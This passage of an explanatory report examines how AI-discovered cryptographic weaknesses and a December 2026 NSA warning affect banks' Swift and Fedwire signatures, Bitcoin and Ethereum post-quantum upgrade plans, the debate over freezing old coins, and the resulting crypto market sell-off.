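To find out, regulators would have to ask banks for their inventories, which would then become an attractive target for thieves. The regulators have promised in a memo to tell banks within 72 hours if the regulators' own systems leak banks' data, but Pape notes that nobody can enforce the memo. Banks might reasonably want a firmer commitment before handing over a list of their weakest systems.

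Examiners may also have lost some of their power to push banks. Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue or escalate formal criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Warren argued that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI threats. For example, if a bank has no encryption inventory but hasn't yet suffered a loss, an examiner may struggle to show that the problem is serious enough.

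The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which the Treasury and the Bank of England chair, published a roadmap for finance in January. The group said that its statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations" and that the target dates could change with the risk (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2026), which would allow changes in response to the AI findings.

The Federal Reserve can also influence banks through Fedwire, the system it runs for large dollar payments. Like the central banks behind TARGET, it could announce a date after which Fedwire would reject old signatures. Cutting a bank off from Fedwire would be dangerous, however. In January the Citi Institute, Citi's research arm, cited an estimate that a quantum attack on one large US bank's access to Fedwire could cost the economy $2.0 trillion to $3.3 trillion. The estimate assumes that the failure would spread to other banks and freeze payments,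 which emergency lending by the Federal Reserve might partly prevent.

### Who sets the hardest deadline

On 17 September, nearly three weeks before OpenAI released the October papers, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?* by Meghji (2026), a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC. The paper argues that US banks face their hardest cryptographic deadline from Swift and foreign supervisors, not from US authorities. It proposes four fixes, three of which require no new legal powers from Congress.

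A US bank that makes international payments can hardly do without Swift, and Swift's release 8.0 is mandatory. The federal deadlines of 2030 and 2031 apply to government systems. A bank that works for the government, for example by issuing cards to federal employees, might also have to meet them, but only if officials finalise the rule for contractors and it covers that work.

Foreign supervisors have been less demanding. Pape (2026) reports in *ECB tells banks* that the ECB's July letter covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, but the plans it asked for didn't have to mention encryption. FINMA recommends that Swiss institutions have a roadmap by mid-2027. In December, the Bank of England pressed lenders to hurry but didn't publicly change any dates. These requests can still affect a global bank's head office, because its branches often share software.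 They have little effect on a community bank with no foreign branches, which may reach Swift through a larger bank.

Events in December partly supported Meghji. In its advisory, the NSA called for speed but set no deadline for private banks. Google's March deadline for certificates in Chrome will affect some banks' websites more than four months before Swift offers release 8.0, but it is much easier to meet.

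But the US government knows about the undisclosed weaknesses, and details of those would help a bank more than another deadline. Sharing those details across borders is difficult. Martin Moloney of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, acknowledged on 3 December that it is hard for regulators to develop suitable protections. Quinn (2026), in *Banks Face Multibillion-Dollar Cyber Overhaul*, adds that countries' differing national security priorities make this harder. A bank with offices in New York, London and Frankfurt might receive different information from each government but still have to run one payment system.

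Swift's timetable also limits how early a bank can finish. However much it spent, the Ohio bank couldn't move its Swift messages to post-quantum signatures before Swift upgrades its network. Until then, it has to rely on tight control of its Swift equipment and limits on unusual payments.

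## Cryptocurrency developers, exchanges and investors

Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest cryptocurrency networks, have no staff who could halt or reverse a forged payment, as banks often can. On 3 December, the day after the NSA's advisory, bitcoin fell to its lowest price since August 2024, and nine of its developers promised to draft proposals for new signatures by the end of January. Ethereum's developers already had a plan and dropped another feature to concentrate on it. By 7 December neither network had replaced the signatures that protect its users' money.

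### Why blockchains are more exposed than banks

A blockchain is a public record of payments, and thousands of computers called nodes each keep and check a copy. When somebody spends bitcoin, the nodes check the signature but nothing else about the payer, so they couldn't tell the owner from a thief who had worked out the secret key. Roberts points out that blockchain transfers are also final.

Bitcoin and Ethereum both use elliptic-curve signatures. Public keys are visible on a blockchain, as they are at a bank, but a bank's old key becomes useless once the bank replaces it and everyone rejects the old certificate. On a blockchain, the old key controls the coins until their owner moves them.

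Most Bitcoin addresses hide the public key behind a hash, a short code that nobody knows how to turn back into the key. Spending from an address permanently reveals its key in the public record, which exposes any coins left at the address or sent to it later. Some of the oldest coins never had this protection because their addresses showed the key from the start. Stone (2026), in *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?*, cites an estimate by the data firm Glassnode that 6.26 million bitcoin, about 31% of the supply, have visible public keys. At $47,000 each, they would be worth nearly $300 billion.

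Nobody can order an upgrade to Bitcoin. Its developers can only publish new software and hope that the people who run nodes install it, whereas Cloudflare can set a date for upgrading its own servers.

### The October debate

Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network's development, responded to the October papers within a day. On 7 October he told cryptocurrency holders to "brace for the possibility" that AI would break their signatures, "in the worst case in months not years". He suggested they "calmly begin planning" for a "bunker mode", in which they would move their funds to new addresses. Wise (2026), in *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake*, reported his warning as a prediction that AI would break elliptic curves within months, which is stronger than what Drake said.

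Moving coins to a new address helps because an attacker who sees only the hash has no public key to work on. The protection ends when the owner next spends from that address, which reveals the key. If 50 million holders each tried to make one transfer at once and Bitcoin processed 500,000 a day, the transfers would take 100 days, which is a reason to plan early.

Critics thought Drake's advice was too drastic. According to Stone, Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, saw "no evidence whatsoever" that the mathematics had weakened, and Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin advised against rushing to move funds. Lindell was right about the published evidence. The December disclosures gave Drake's warning more support but didn't settle the argument, because the companies have not said whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves.

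Dragonfly's Haseeb Qureshi, who put the chance that everything was fine at 95%, replied in a post titled "Against Cryptographic Doomerism". He still wanted blockchains to make decisions faster, even if they became less decentralised for a while. To help a chain survive a successful attack, he also called for a compulsory backup signature system, which would leave what Roberts calls "a clunky copy of everyone's transactions".

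Such a backup might attach a second, post-quantum signature to every payment. If elliptic curves failed, the network could ignore the first signature and rely on the second. But this would only cover owners who had already registered a backup key, and the extra signatures would take up as much space as a full upgrade. Roberts didn't know whether Qureshi's idea would work. Faster decisions are also risky, because a mistake in the new code could lose people's money.

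### How a blockchain changes its signatures

Developers first write a rule for how nodes check the new signatures. Once enough of the network enforces the rule, owners can create new keys and addresses. On Bitcoin, each owner then has to use the old signature one last time to send their coins to a new address, because installing the new software doesn't protect coins left at an old one.

Bitcoin's developers are considering hash-based signatures, which depend only on hash functions. In a simple version, the signer prepares two secret numbers for each binary digit of a message's fingerprint and publishes their hashes. To sign, the signer reveals the first number of a pair if the digit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare them with the published hashes. Signing a 256-digit fingerprint reveals 256 numbers of 32 bytes each, so the signature is 8,192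 bytes. Modern versions are more efficient and let people use a key many times, but their signatures are still large.

The smallest signature in SLH-DSA, NIST's hash-based standard, takes up 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for Bitcoin's newest elliptic-curve signatures. A Bitcoin block, the batch of payments that the network adds about every ten minutes, can hold about 6,500 simple payments with the 64-byte signatures, but would hold about 470 with SLH-DSA. Fees would probably rise sharply unless developers found a smaller design or users accepted bigger blocks.

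A block would hold about 930 payments signed with ML-DSA, twice as many as with hash-based signatures. But ML-DSA depends on lattices, and the lattice papers made Anthropic somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run. Hash-based signatures would not add another mathematical assumption, because Bitcoin already relies on hash functions for its addresses and for mining, the process that adds new blocks.

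### What developers had agreed by early December

On 3 December 2026 nine developers made post-quantum signatures for Bitcoin their "top priority" (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues, 2026, *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization*). They intend to draft a signature scheme, the rules for using it and at least one new type of address by the end of January 2027. They cited the discoveries that the US government had mentioned the day before, but said they knew of no concrete attack and had no private information. Their decision is therefore not independent evidence that elliptic curves are weak.

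The nine signed as individuals, and Bitcoin's users will decide whether to adopt the proposals. The upgrade has no activation date, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Expect Hash-Based Signature Drafts by January 2027* (2026). Bitcoin's last major upgrade, Taproot, which introduced the 64-byte signatures, took nearly four years from proposal to activation in 2021. The one before it, SegWit, which increased capacity, took about 20 months and became active in 2017. At those speeds, an upgrade drafted in January 2027 would become active between September 2028 and late 2030, and owners would still have to move their coins. An emergency might shorten this, but the drafts have yet to go through public review.

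Ethereum was further ahead. On 25 November, Danga (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* that foundation researchers had chosen a single hash function for the upgrade, based on one Ethereum already uses. A proposal called EIP-8141 would let accounts use leanSPHINCS, a hash-based signature scheme. But according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Quantum-Resistant Account Plan Needs Compatible Wallets* (2026), the scheme is not yet supported by any live wallet, the software people use to hold keys and make payments.

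Another draft, described in EconoTimes' *Ethereum's EIP-8288 Draft Omits leanPCS From Signature Plan* (2026), would save space by having nodes check many signatures together and produce one proof per block that all of them are valid. The SLH-DSA signatures for a block of 200 payments would take up about 1.6 megabytes, compared with 13 kilobytes for today's signatures. A single proof could replace them, but someone would have to compute it in time for each block. In *Ethereum’s Quantum-Safe Privacy Push Faces Scaling Costs*, Brooks (2026) reports heavy computing demands, limited network capacity and disputes over which scheme to use.

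In early December, Ethereum's developers agreed to drop a feature called FOCIL from their planned Hegotá upgrade so they could focus on post-quantum security, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), an AI-generated news report. FOCIL would have made it harder for the computers that assemble blocks to exclude payments. Dropping a major feature shows more commitment than a statement would, though it doesn't mean the post-quantum signatures are ready.

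| Network | Step | Status in early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bitcoin | BIP-360, an earlier proposal for quantum resistance | Draft, not active |
| Bitcoin | New signatures and address type | Drafts promised by the end of January 2027 |
| Ethereum | Single hash function for the upgrade | Chosen by Foundation researchers |
| Ethereum | EIP-8141, accounts with new signatures | Proposed; no live wallet supports leanSPHINCS |
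| Ethereum | EIP-8288, one proof per block | Draft without a reference implementation |

### Coins that nobody moves

Some owners will never move their coins to new addresses because they have died or lost their keys. According to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Target End of January 2027 for Quantum-Resistant Proposals* (2026), about 1.1 million coins are linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified creator, and all have visible public keys. They would be worth about $52 billion at $47,000 each.

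If the network leaves coins at old addresses alone, anyone who breaks elliptic-curve cryptography can take and sell them, which would lower Bitcoin's price. Jameson Lopp and other developers proposed in July 2025 that Bitcoin should eventually reject old signatures. Under their plan, nodes would stop accepting payments to old addresses three years after the upgrade and block spending from them two years later.

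Opponents regard this as confiscation. An owner who is in prison, or an heir who finds a key in 2035, would lose the money without having done anything wrong. Many people also bought bitcoin because no authority could freeze it. Lopp's plan might let some owners recover frozen coins by proving they know the words from which their wallet generated its keys. But wallets only began using the standard word lists in 2013, so this wouldn't help the owners of the oldest coins.

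The case for freezing vulnerable coins gets stronger as forgery becomes more likely, because a signature that anyone can forge no longer proves ownership. But if the community can't agree on a freeze, Bitcoin could split into two currencies, as it did in 2017 in a dispute over transaction capacity.

The danger to Satoshi's coins also depends on the cost of an attack. They appear to be split among about 22,000 keys, with 50 coins each, so each key protects about $2.35 million. A thief who had to spend $10 million per key would lose money on every one. A large exchange that protects 100,000 coins with only a few keys would be a much better target.

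Investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted by Stone, imagines a thief who drains Satoshi's coins, bets on a lower price and then announces the theft. This scenario weakens the argument that a thief would steal slowly to protect the price, because a thief who has bet against bitcoin would profit from a crash.

On 3 December, hours after the US warning, four wallets that had been inactive since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 coins to newer address formats, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. Nobody has established why. The owners may have wanted better protection or planned to sell, or the timing may have been a coincidence. A transfer by anyone else who had the secret keys would look the same, so the transfers are not evidence of a broken algorithm. If the original owners made them, they show that a wallet can go unused for nearly 17 years without being abandoned.

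### Exchanges, custodians and stablecoins

After Anthropic published the lattice papers but before the NSA's advisory, Coinbase said that the research "does not break Bitcoin or Ethereum". It added that the findings didn't affect the hash-based signatures under consideration (Tangermann, 2026, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*). Coinbase was right about the lattice papers, but its statement did not cover the undisclosed weaknesses.

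On 7 December CoinLab's *BlackRock, Coinbase, Fidelity back Bitcoin post-quantum plan* (2026) reported that a nine-member Bitcoin Security Consortium would fund, review and test the developers' January proposals. BlackRock and Fidelity run funds that hold bitcoin, so these members have a financial interest in calming investors. The consortium's money could still speed up testing, but it can't make node operators adopt the proposals.

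Exchanges and custodians, which hold coins for customers, can reduce their exposure without waiting for an upgrade. They can move coins from addresses with visible keys to unused addresses, spread them over more keys and stop reusing addresses. They would have to do this gradually and carefully, because a transfer to the wrong address cannot be reversed.

Issuers of stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value such as one dollar, have more control. The two largest, Tether and Circle, can freeze tokens at a particular address, so they could stop a thief who hadn't yet exchanged the tokens. The issuers' own keys need the most protection, because someone who could sign as the issuer might create new tokens with no dollars behind them.

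### The market reaction

Roberts says the October papers caused "barely a ripple in the market". But bitcoin was down 13% by 7:13 a.m. in New York on 3 December and traded as low as $50,926, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). Cybersecurity companies benefited from the same fears, and Cloudflare's shares rose 15% that day.

Borrowing made the fall in cryptocurrencies steeper. When prices drop far enough, exchanges automatically close the positions of traders who bought with borrowed money, and these forced sales push prices down further. The forced sales came to more than $2.2 billion in 24 hours. Investors also withdrew a net $715.6 million from US bitcoin funds on 3 December, according to CryptoDesk's *Bitcoin Developers Set a January Deadline After the $4 Billion Capitulation* (2026). The $4 billion in its title is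 Glassnode's estimate of the losses that holders took by selling that day, the most on record.

Bitcoin fell again, to $44,392, on the evening of 5 December, the day OpenAI and Anthropic said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public. By 7 December it had recovered to about $46,500 (Tangermann, 2026, *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*). That was 20% lower than a week earlier and over 40% lower than in early September. The recovery reversed less than a fifth of the week's fall, and the companies' reassurance may have contributed little to it.

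James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares attributed the selling on 3 December "in significant part" to fears about cryptography. The timing supports this, but other news had already weakened the market. *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption* (Mawson, 2026) mentions a $6.3 billion hack of the exchange Binance in October, uncertainty over US regulation and expectations of tighter monetary policy. Tangermann's percentages imply that bitcoin fell from at least $77,500 in early September to about $58,000 by the end of November. About three-fifths of the fall in dollars therefore came before the NSA's advisory, although rumours about encryption may have caused some of it.

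Investors seem to have been selling cryptocurrencies in general rather than judging which network would upgrade first. Ether, Ethereum's currency, fell sharply along with bitcoin on 3 December, even though Ethereum's developers had a more advanced plan. Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, called bitcoin's price "a prediction market" on whether developers would finish the upgrade before quantum computers arrived. That description leaves out interest rates and the Binance hack, which also affect the price, and attackers may not need a quantum computer to exploit the undisclosed weaknesses.
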